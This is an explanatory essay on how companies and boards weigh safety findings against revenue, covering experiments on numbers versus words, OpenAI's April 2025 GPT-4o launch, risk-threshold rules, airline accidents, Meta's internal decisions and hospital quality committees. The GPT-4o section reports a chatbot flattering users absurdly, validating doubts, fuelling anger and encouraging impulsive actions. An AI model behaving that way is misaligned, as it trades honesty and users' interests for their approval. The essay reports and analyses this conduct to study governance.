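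The effect persisted when participants had money at stake. In one experiment, they hired a real online worker and earned a bonus based on that worker's score in a trivia game. They saw each candidate's results in a maths game and a game about judging angles. The maths result predicted trivia performance better. When only the angles score appeared as a number, participants favoured candidates who were good at angles more, and earned 6 percent less than participants who saw the maths score as a number.

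Chang and colleagues think numbers sway people partly because they are easy to compare. Scores such as 75/100 and 25/100 swayed people more than the equivalent 51/68 and 23/92. In a representative sample of 602 American adults, people who felt comfortable with numbers were swayed more, while actual skill with numbers made no significant difference. If this holds for executives, who presumably feel more comfortable with numbers than most people, figures in a joint forum could sway them more than numbers swayed the average participant.

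These experiments are limited evidence about meetings because people chose alone, usually in a survey of a few minutes, and the stakes were small or imaginary. In a meeting, a colleague can point out what a number leaves out. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the effect could disappear or reverse when people find it distasteful to quantify something, as in moral trade-offs. A patient's death may be such a case. Earlier research shows that one victim's story can move people more than statistics about many, so a safety committee that hears about a single harmed patient could give that risk too much weight.

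In the experiments, the words and the numbers carried nearly the same information, so favouring the numbers was a mistake. Most safety concerns are different. A tester's unease often has less evidence behind it than a usage figure from thousands of customers, and giving it less weight can be correct. The experiments suggest that managers will give it even less weight just because it comes in words, but the results can't show how much weight it deserves.

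### Treating the choice as a business decision

Revenue figures could also change what kind of decision people think they are making. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to imagine managing a company in a polluting industry that had agreed to limit its emissions. People who faced a small chance of a small fine for breaking the agreement complied less than people who faced no fine. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Tenbrunsel and Messick argued that the weak penalty led people to calculate whether complying was worth the cost.

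By the same reasoning, a return-on-investment slide could lead a committee to treat possible injuries as one more cost. But the experiment tested fines, not revenue reports. *Seeing Green* (Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues, 2013), a later set of studies, tested something closer to this situation. People who had just seen words or pictures about money were more likely to think in business terms and more willing to act unethically.

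Studies of such subtle money cues have replicated poorly. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at dozens of sites, found that a faint image of money had essentially no effect on people's support for the existing social system. Lodder and colleagues pooled 246 money-cue experiments in 2019 and found a modest average effect, along with clear signs that journals had published successes more readily than failures. Neither project directly tested business framing, and a revenue report is much more prominent than a faint picture of a banknote. Still, the framing argument is a weaker reason to separate safety from revenue than the evidence on hidden profiles and numbers.

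### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that users liked but testers were uneasy about. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. Sycophancy in a chatbot means pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

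The new version then went through the company's usual checks. Automated evaluations scored its abilities and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on what a malicious user could do with it, but also tested its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts talked to it in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to look at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

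Automated evaluations of a version of ChatGPT known inside OpenAI as HH generally looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. This return rate had become an important measure for the product team. The deployment checks included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published model guidelines discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

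OpenAI and its employees gave different accounts of how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found HH too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three of them said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had to consider a specific problem that its own guidelines warned about, which deserves more weight than a vague feeling.

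OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back a version with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the version because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and finished the rollout on April 25.

Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

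OpenAI replaced HH with a March update called GG, which was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three people who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

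OpenAI then changed how it decides on launches. It committed to considering blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including problems with deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update.

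Pressure to grow continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Staff would have to apply OpenAI's new commitments under these conditions, though this doesn't show that the company broke them.

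The launch decision is the clearest published example of a company letting usage figures outweigh a qualitative warning. The warning was at least partly mentioned and considered, so the failure was in how OpenAI weighed it. This case isn't enough to determine why OpenAI misjudged it. The testers expressed their concerns in words, while the evidence for launching was largely numerical, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. But the numbers also pointed towards growth, and they included safety results as well as usage figures. A manager with no interest in revenue might have made the same choice after seeing a set of passed tests and a few vague complaints.

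This launch also became famous because it went badly. Testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that turned out fine, and without knowing how often that happened, nobody can say whether OpenAI generally gives their opinions too little weight. It is unclear whether a separate forum would have stopped the launch. None of the formal evaluations tested for sycophancy, so a safety committee that relied on them would have seen passing results. If the committee had talked to the testers and had no usage figures to weigh against their unease, it might have asked for another week.

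### Giving safety findings a number

One remedy is to put numbers on safety findings too. The experiment with the software engineers supports this, since people chose much the same way whether both attributes had numbers or neither did. A test that counts how often a model flatters people would have given OpenAI's testers a figure to present alongside the return rate, and Anthropic's earlier work suggests that such a test was feasible to build.

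Even a hunch can be expressed as a number. Suppose three of ten expert testers would hold back a new version. "30 percent of expert testers advise against launching" is harder to ignore than "some testers feel it's off". But with ten testers, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from about 7 to 65 percent. An A/B test on a hundred thousand users gives a much narrower range, so a manager who wants to launch can fairly call the safety figure weak. The percentage also leaves out what the three testers disliked, which may be the most useful thing they know.

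The stronger objection is that people can overlook whatever nobody has counted. If they favour numbers over words, they will probably also neglect safety risks that have no score in favour of those that do. Chang and colleagues give the example of an organisation that can measure the diversity of its staff much more easily than how included they feel. English hospital boards had a similar problem when infection control and waiting times, which regulators measured, came to dominate their priorities.

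OpenAI had many measurements of safety and behaviour in April 2025, and the good results were part of the case for launching. Another test would have helped only if it had measured sycophancy. The next fault may be a different one that nobody has thought to test for. The first sign of it will be a tester's feeling that something is wrong, so a forum that accepts only quantified findings would miss it.

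Boards can use numbers where they exist and still give weight to findings that can't be quantified. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises presenters to stress the size of anything they can't quantify. For instance, a tester could point out that a change in tone affects every conversation. A board could also ask for the revenue case in words first, such as "slightly more users came back", and look at the exact figures later. This would recreate the condition in which neither attribute had a number, though nobody seems to have tried it in a boardroom.

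OpenAI has promised to block launches on testers' judgement alone, so a finding without a number can be enough to stop a launch. But someone still has to decide how serious the testers' concern must be, often while looking at good usage figures.

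## How the rule for deciding trades safety against money

After hearing the testers' concerns and the usage figures, the forum's members must decide yes or no. They can reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, depending on whether they use a trade-off rule or a threshold rule.

Under the trade-off rule, a company releases a product if

R > p × L

R is the revenue the release would bring in, p is the probability that it causes a particular harm, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss, which is the average loss over many launches like this one. Under the threshold rule, the company releases the product only if

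p ≤ t

where t is a limit chosen in advance. Passing the limit doesn't oblige the company to launch, since it can still turn down a safe product that nobody would buy. But no amount of revenue makes up for failing it.

Suppose an update would bring in $40 million, and the harm would cost $2 billion. The break-even probability is R divided by L, or 2 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is $20 million, so the company would release the update under the trade-off rule. Now suppose the sales team doubles its forecast to $80 million. The break-even probability rises to 4 percent, so the company will accept twice the risk, although the product hasn't changed. A fixed risk threshold of 0.5 percent would block the update under either forecast.

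### When nobody knows the risk exactly

Testers can rarely give a single figure for p. Suppose they put it between 0.1 and 4 percent, which means an expected loss of $2 million to $80 million. To apply the trade-off rule, someone has to average over that range. If every value is equally likely, the average is 2.05 percent and the expected loss is $41 million, so the company narrowly rejects a $40 million update. But the testers may consider each doubling of the risk equally likely, so that p is as likely to be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent as between 2 and 4 percent. The average is then about 1.06 percent and the expected loss is $21 million, so the company approves the update.

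| Rule and estimate of p | Revenue of $40 million | Revenue of $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off, every value equally likely (average 2.05%) | Refuse | Release |
| Trade-off, every doubling equally likely (average 1.06%) | Release | Release |
| Threshold of 0.5%, using either average | Refuse | Refuse |
| Threshold of 0.5%, using the top of the range (4%) | Refuse | Refuse |

The higher forecast also removes the financial reason to keep testing. At a forecast of $40 million, a perfect test would let the company launch if the true risk was below 2 percent and hold back otherwise. If every value in the testers' range is equally likely, that information is worth about $9 million. At $80 million, no value in that range would change the decision, so the test is worth nothing. Under the threshold rule, the team has a reason to keep testing whatever the forecast, because it can't launch until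 it shows the risk is low enough.

The threshold rule has a gap too if it doesn't specify which estimate counts. A manager could use the bottom of the range, 0.1 percent, and declare that the update passes. A company can prevent this by requiring the top of the range to fall below the limit, but it will then hold back some safe products only because nobody has studied them enough.

### The trade-off inside a threshold

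Critics object that a threshold only hides a trade-off. Nobody can explain why t should be 0.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent without considering what each limit would cost, and a limit of zero would forbid nearly everything. If the potential loss is $2 billion, 0.5 percent is the break-even probability for a launch worth $10 million, so whoever chose that limit has in effect valued every launch at $10 million. When the limit blocks a $40 million update with a 1 percent risk, the company gives up $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. If the update is to a medical product, the company also gives up its benefit to patients.

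This is correct, but the timing of the trade-off matters, because choosing the limit beforehand removes the pressure of a pending launch. Someone who sets a limit in January doesn't know which launch it will block or whose bonus depends on that launch. By the launch meeting everyone knows both, and they may already have seen good usage figures, as OpenAI had when it decided to release its GPT-4o update.

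The limit works only if it is hard to change. If the committee can raise t at the launch meeting, it will face the same pressure as before. A company could require a different body to approve any change, and apply the new limit only to later products. Even then, there would be some pressure on the estimate of p, because a tester who knows that 0.6 percent will block a launch has a reason to look for assumptions that give 0.4 percent. The risk thresholds that some AI developers have published have the same problem. OpenAI's directors have a different kind of rule, a legal requirement to consider only the company's mission on safety questions, which is meant to remove R from the decision.

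The trade-off rule also involves an unstated choice about whose losses to include in L. Fines, lawsuits and departing customers cost the company money, but the victims' own losses do so only to the extent that a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it pay. Two committees could apply the same formula to the same product and disagree because only one counted the victims' own losses.

### Airlines near their profit targets

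Both rules assume that people weigh money and risk the same way every quarter. Richard Cyert and James March gave reasons to doubt this in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a company as a coalition of groups with conflicting goals. The groups seldom settle on an exchange rate between, say, sales and safety. They tend to deal with one goal at a time, often whichever is in trouble. Managers judge trouble against an aspiration level, a target based on their own past results and those of similar companies. They search for a fix when they miss the target and are free to turn to something else once they meet it.

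This seems to imply that safety loses attention whenever profits fall short. Two studies of airlines found something more complicated.

Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, based his study on Cyert and March's theory, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). He examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when profits were very close to target, and became less likely as profits moved away in either direction. An accident was 7 percent less likely for each 10 percent that profits deviated from the target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents and found the same pattern.

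Madsen doubted that anyone at these airlines consciously cut safety spending to hit a target. He thought people take risks to reach a goal without noticing. The pattern makes sense if small savings matter most when they can decide whether an airline meets its target. An airline slightly short of its target might reach it by postponing some maintenance, while one far short gains little from doing so and one far ahead has no need to. But Madsen studied accident records and financial results, so he could not observe whether managers made such choices. Some earlier studies had found that safety improved with profits and others that it declined, which could happen if researchers fitted straight lines to different parts of Madsen's curve.

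In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD studied what airlines did after an accident. They combined accident records from airlines around the world with data on which aircraft each airline bought and sold, counting only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing a model with a poor safety record is expensive, because the airline sells at a discount and buys at a premium, so one might expect rich airlines to do it more.

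Gaba and Greve found the opposite, they wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29 percent. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50 percent more likely to sell. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their fleet was worst. Gaba and Greve think this is because a prosperous airline can survive a scandal but a weak one may not, so the weak airline's managers treat another crash as a threat to the company's existence.

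Airlines that sell aircraft don't necessarily have fewer accidents. Gaba and Greve noted good evidence that airlines' safety records get worse when margins are low. In INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones*, Greve suggested how both findings could be true. Top managers decide on the fleet, and they know what a crash would do to the company. Staff further down may be trimming costs in ways that each make flying slightly less safe, without seeing the overall effect. The top managers may replace aircraft partly because they suspect this is happening. But an airline with thin margins may also sell planes for reasons other than safety. An accident can scare away passengers, so the airline may need the cash or need fewer seats.

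Both studies are hard to reconcile with the claim that financial pressure always crowds out safety. If it did, accidents should increase steadily as an airline's finances worsen, but Madsen found fewer accidents far below target than near it. Financially weak airlines should also respond least to an accident, but they responded most. Financial pressure could still crowd out safety in some circumstances, such as when an airline narrowly misses its target or when nobody at the top can see the danger in a cost cut.

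This suggests that a joint forum's most dangerous meeting may come in an ordinary quarter rather than a terrible one. If $40 million would turn a near miss into a success, a manager whose bonus depends on the target will value it at more than $40 million and, under the trade-off rule, accept more risk to get it. Madsen advised reminding people that safety comes first when results are close to target. A threshold would work better than a reminder, provided that the people chasing the target don't also estimate the risk.

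### Meta's limit on lost revenue

In February 2026, five American senators asked Meta how it evaluates trade-offs between engagement and user safety, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt demands answers from Meta on youth safety allegations* (2026). Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz had already reported part of the answer in November 2025, when he described some of the company's internal documents in an investigation of scam advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

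According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote, adding that the allowance had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake as well as scams. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

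If staff treated the $135 million as a limit, the rule capped lost revenue regardless of the harm. A threshold rule usually caps risk instead, regardless of revenue. Meta estimated in November 2024 that the scam ads with the most legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and $135 million is less than 4 percent of that. The team could probably have removed more than 4 percent of those ads within the limit, because Meta sells ad space by auction and another advertiser can fill the empty slot, replacing some of the lost revenue.

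Some of the documents fit Stone's account better. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from an estimated 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. That cut is much larger than the 0.15 percent limit, so either the limit was loose or Meta expected legitimate ads to replace most of the lost revenue. Stone said the 10.1 percent estimate was too high because it included many legitimate ads.

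Meta's rule for banning advertisers shows how a threshold can imply an exchange rate between wrongful bans and missed fraud. Horwitz reported that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. If the only choices were to ban or do nothing, that threshold would suit a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. But Meta could also charge likely scammers more for their ads. Stone said tests of these higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

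The documents also show why it matters which losses are included in L. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads and regarded some as certain, so p was 100 percent. The trade-off rule still favoured keeping the ads, because the riskiest ones earned about $7 billion a year. That result depends on L including Meta's fines but not what users lost to the scammers. According to the November 2024 document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them to. Stone denied that this was company policy and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. He also said that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's approach.

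A second Reuters article, by Horwitz and Engen Tham in December 2025, described a team that had been reducing scams from Chinese advertisers. In the second half of 2024, the share of Meta's revenue from China that came from ads for scams and other banned content fell by more than half, from 19 percent to 9 percent. A later document attributed a request that the team pause its work to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done.

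### Teenagers' default privacy

The fullest public record of Meta weighing growth against safety comes from its opponents in court. American school districts sued Meta and other social media companies over harm to students, and their lawyers quoted Meta's internal messages and testimony in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). One dispute was over whether Instagram should make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that fewer strangers could contact them. The default mattered because few users ever change their settings.

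Growth estimates played a large part in that decision, and at Meta they are revenue metrics. Meta earns nearly all of its income from advertising, and to keep that income it must maintain or increase its number of users and their engagement, as Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

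In 2019, after interviews with young users, a Meta researcher recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default. The company asked its growth team how this would affect user numbers. By the following spring, the team had estimated a loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. By Meta's figures, the change would also mean 5.4 million fewer unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In April 2020, Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not change the default.

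Meta considered the default again that August. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now". Only the growth team recommended "Don't Launch (Now)", because it expected to lose 2.2 percent of teenage daily users within five years. Meta did not launch the default in 2020 because, according to one internal message, "the growth impact was too high".

These figures imply a rough exchange rate: 5.4 million interactions a day is 1.97 billion a year, or about 1,300 for each monthly teenage user whom Meta expected to keep. The school districts' lawyers put the yearly total at 1.9 billion and say all of these interactions were between adults and minors, although they introduce the daily figure only as unwanted interactions. The two estimates also come from different exhibits and may assume different versions of the default. Nothing in the lawyers' account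 suggests that anyone at Meta calculated this ratio.

Unlike OpenAI's testers, the safety teams at Meta had put a number on the risk. They also had the support of five of the six teams, but they still lost. If the lawyers' account is accurate, the growth estimate prevailed because of how Meta's leaders made the decision, and more time on the agenda would probably not have helped.

One argument against the default had nothing to do with revenue. In an internal note, Meta's researchers argued that the default would keep new users from making good connections with people they didn't already know. The school districts' lawyers dismiss the note as a justification that leaders ordered after deciding, and they quote a request for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". Still, some of the teenagers the growth team expected to lose would presumably have left because the app had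 become less useful to them.

Meta's defence is that it acted on the problem in stages. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta said that in 2021 it stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to. The same year, it announced that new American users under 16 would have private accounts by default. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in 2026 that there were "no silver bullets" and that many measures had to add up. According to *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition*, the 2021 default only preselected the private option on a sign-up screen, and Meta did not extend the default to all teenagers until the end of 2024.

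The same lawyers describe other decisions in which lost growth limited which safety changes Meta would make. Staff working on a reminder to take a break from Instagram planned to "disregard" any version that materially hurt growth, engagement or revenue. Hiding like counts made users compare themselves with others less, but tests showed a 1 percent fall in advertising revenue. Meta decided not to hide the counts by default and released the feature in 2021 as an option, which 0.72 percent of users turned on.

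Meta also had a limit on harm. Engineers could change the ranking algorithm, which decides what users see, as long as safety worsened by no more than 0.24 percent for teenagers or 0.1 percent for users in general. This threshold still allows a trade-off, because it permits a little harm from each change regardless of the change's purpose. Ten changes that each used the full allowance would make safety for teenagers about 2.4 percent worse. An expert witness for Meta conceded that it was "intuitively plausible" that the looser limit protected teenagers less than it should. The looser limit may have a statistical explanation, since measurements of a smaller group vary more by chance.

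No court has ruled on whether the lawyers' account of these decisions is right. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to throw out one of the school districts' cases before trial. It also refused to throw out a separate case by state attorneys general against Meta, finding that the two sides disputed important facts. The states' trial began in August 2026 and ended within days, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). That is about 8.5 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing and had warned that damages could reach $1.4 trillion, Platformer reported.

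The settlement covers many features and a separate dispute about data from children under 13, so nobody can say how much of it is due to the delay over private accounts. But it shows how hard L is to estimate, because Meta's worst case was about 80 times what it agreed to pay. For a decision worth $1 billion, the break-even probability is nearly 6 percent if the loss is $17.1 billion and 0.07 percent if it is $1.4 trillion. An executive applying the trade-off rule in 2020 could have defended almost any decision by choosing a loss between those two figures.

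Some of the settlement's terms replace Meta's judgement with fixed limits. Fortune (2026) reported that teenagers get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and that only a parent can lift this limit. Meta therefore can't lift it because of a growth forecast. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, objects that the limits take control away from teenagers, and that a parent who relaxes them can see the usernames of everyone who messages their child.

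EFF also noted that the settlement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for teenagers. Within a year, commercial age-checking methods must mistake no more than 3 percent of 13-to-15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta could therefore meet these targets by classifying more borderline users as under 18, and any adults among them would have to appeal to get their accounts back to normal.

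## What a separate quality committee changes in a hospital

Meta's safety staff had to compete with the growth team within the same decision. Many hospital boards try to avoid that contest by setting up a separate quality committee, where a few directors and hospital leaders can discuss infections and medication errors without losing time to a finance item that runs over. The full board still controls the budget, so the committee's influence depends largely on what it reports back to the board.

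### What the committee sees

Mort (2026), in *Quality Committees Matter More During Times Like These*, an article for the American Hospital Association, describes a quality committee's usual duties. The committee makes sure the hospital has a quality plan and follows the regulations. It reviews cases in which patients came to harm, then checks that managers followed up and made the promised improvements. Its members question managers but don't take over their work. They also can't expect the hospital to fund every safety proposal, because other people negotiate the budget.

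*Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* (Brown, 2019) gives the most detailed account of what such committees read. Brown reviewed a year of board and committee papers at eight Australian public hospitals, interviewed 39 directors and managers, and observed one committee meeting at each hospital. The meetings lasted 50 to 120 minutes. Even the shortest gave quality more time than the 45 minutes it would get in a three-hour board meeting that follows the 25 percent guideline.

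Much of the evidence of harm reached only the quality committee. Seven of the eight hospitals regularly sent it a separate incident report, and six sent it reviews of serious incidents, but none scheduled either for the full board. The eighth hospital had no separate incident report, but all its directors attended the committee. Four hospitals presented patients' stories or individual cases to the board, so directors there could hear about one patient in detail without seeing the regular reviews of the others.

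The dashboards, which are one-page summaries of key figures, differed in the same way:

| Measure | Hospitals with it on the main board dashboard | Hospitals with it on any board or committee dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Medication incidents | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Falls | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Pressure injuries | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Targets for access to care | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

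Nearly every hospital that tracked access targets showed them to the full board, but half of those that tracked serious incidents showed them only to the quality committee. One reason may be that state governments set many of the measures. At five hospitals, between 45 and 94 percent of the measures on the dashboard came from agreements with the state.

Leaving a figure off the board's dashboard can be sensible, since the committee exists to spare the board from reading everything. Brown also points out that serious incidents are usually too rare for a monthly count to show much about whether care is improving. But the committee may not get useful information either, which is a bigger worry. Of the seven separate incident reports, four included a written explanation of the data, two included the hospital's planned actions, and none included a comparison with other hospitals.

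Hospitals differed even in how they handled patient survey results, which each state government sent its hospitals in a standard format. Five hospitals passed the full results to the board or quality committee, four of them with a paper summarising the problems and the response. Two passed on only one or more figures that also appeared in their agreements with the state. At the last hospital, neither the board nor the committee saw any of the results. All eight had a quality committee, so knowing that a hospital has one reveals little about what its directors learn.

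### Deaths and recommended care

Committees were less common in 2006, so researchers could compare American hospitals with and without them. In *Board engagement in quality*, Jiang, Lockee and colleagues (2008) analysed 562 survey replies from leaders of hospitals and health systems. Sixty-one percent said their board had a quality committee. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency where Jiang worked, summarised the results in *Hospital governing boards are actively engaged in quality oversight*. Mortality from six common conditions was 5.4 percent at hospitals with a committee and 6 percent at those without. If the committees caused the whole difference, they prevented about six deaths for every 1,000 patients with those conditions.

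The team's next paper, *Board oversight of quality* (2009), also looked at process of care, meaning how reliably hospitals gave the recommended treatments. It used 20 such measures, along with a mortality score that combined several death rates and allowed for how ill the patients were. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* gives the results for 490 hospitals, including these:

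| Board practice | Process score, with and without it | Mortality score, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8 and 80.2 | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Has a specific quality item in board meetings | 83.2 and 78.5 | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Helps set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2 and 80.9 | 6.4 and 7.7 |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8 and 80.3 | 6.6 and 7.9 |
| Judges executives partly on quality | 83.1 and 80.4 | 6.6 and 7.6 |
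| Educates its members about quality | 82.8 and 81.9 | 7.0 and 6.9 |

All the differences were statistically significant except those for educating board members. Hospitals with a committee were 3.6 points ahead on process and 1.7 points better on mortality, but the gaps were larger for hospitals with a quality item on the full board's agenda, at 4.7 and 2.1 points. The full board is a joint forum, so these results don't favour a separate committee over discussing quality alongside the board's other business. They don't favour the joint forum either, since a hospital can do both and many presumably did.

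Hospitals did better when their boards had a single committee that dealt only with quality, according to AHRQ's *Several practices of hospital governing boards are linked to improved quality*. They did better still if the chief medical officer sat on that committee. This fits the argument that executives tell a group more when they are full members, although a hospital that puts its senior doctor on the committee may also take quality more seriously in other ways.

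The 2009 paper used an earlier survey of chief executives, apparently the one from 2006, so it probably isn't an independent confirmation. Its mortality gap was still almost three times as large as the first paper's, which suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on which hospitals and deaths the researchers counted. Chief executives are very unlikely to be wrong about whether a committee exists, so these data are more trustworthy than the estimates of how boards divide their time.

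### What else could explain the gap

Small hospitals are less likely to have a quality committee, partly because they have fewer directors to put on one. Probst, Adams and Martin (2010), in *Is Your Hospital's Board Prepared to Govern?*, surveyed the chief executives of 802 rural American hospitals and heard from 209. At critical access hospitals, which have no more than 25 beds, 38 percent of those who responded said their board had a quality or safety committee, compared with 69 percent at other rural hospitals. The boards of critical access hospitals averaged eight members, while those of the other hospitals averaged nearly eleven.

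If small hospitals are less likely to have a quality committee and also have higher death rates, committees will look effective even if they do nothing. In England, *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that heart attack mortality was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower at hospitals with more than 550 beds than at those with fewer than 400. Suppose committees have no effect on mortality, which is 5 percent at 100 larger hospitals and 6.5 percent at 100 small ones, and that 69 of the larger hospitals and 38 of the small ones have committees. Average mortality would be about 5.5 percent at the hospitals with a committee and 6.0 percent at the rest. Size alone would produce a gap of about 0.5 points, compared with the 0.6-point gap in the 2006 survey.

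This only shows what could happen. English hospitals with just under 400 beds are very different from critical access hospitals, and the English study found no significant link between size and deaths from strokes or hip fractures. Among all emergency patients, however, mortality was 0.27 to 0.37 points higher at hospitals with more than 850 beds than at those with fewer than 400. If the American hospitals followed that pattern, their size would have hidden some of the benefit of having a committee.

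As with agenda items, good management could explain both the committee and the better care. *The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality* (Salehnejad, Ali and Proudlove, 2022) used five years of data from English general hospital trusts. It found that trusts with unusually high or low death rates tended to keep them, and that the differences were associated with a measure of management practices drawn from the staff survey. A hospital may therefore have had low mortality for years before it set up a committee. But good management isn't reliably associated with good care. *What is the relationship between hospital management practices and quality of care?*, a review of the worldwide evidence, counted 111 statistical associations between the two, of which 55 were significantly positive, 55 were not significant and one was negative.

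In the 2006 survey, 90 percent of boards with a quality committee also set strategic goals for quality, compared with 68 percent of boards without one, and 91 percent used a dashboard, compared with 79 percent. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a committee can significantly improve a board's oversight. That may be right, because a group that meets only to discuss quality has time to choose goals and ask for better data. But the committee may not have caused these differences, because directors who already cared about quality could have introduced all three.

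One detail in the 2009 results counts against this second explanation. If keen boards adopted every practice and also happened to run better hospitals, then training directors and giving new members an orientation on quality should also have been associated with better care, but neither was. Committees and agenda items may do something that training doesn't, or training may have been a poor sign of keenness.

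*The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* found that only one of the quantitative studies it reviewed reported properly controlling for outside factors that could produce a misleading link (confounding). It doesn't identify the study, but only Jha and Epstein's survey of board chairs received full marks for its methods. In that survey, high-scoring hospitals were more likely to have a quality committee. The survey's methods make this link more credible, but it still can't show whether the committee or the high score came first. Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers on how hospital boards oversee quality and safety. They found that much of the research consisted of American surveys taken at a single point in time, and called the field "relatively inchoate".

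Comparing hospitals that created a committee at different times would be more convincing, but that is hard where nearly every board now has one. By 2010, 88 percent of chief executives in a survey of American health systems said their boards had assigned quality and safety to a standing committee.

### What comes back to the board

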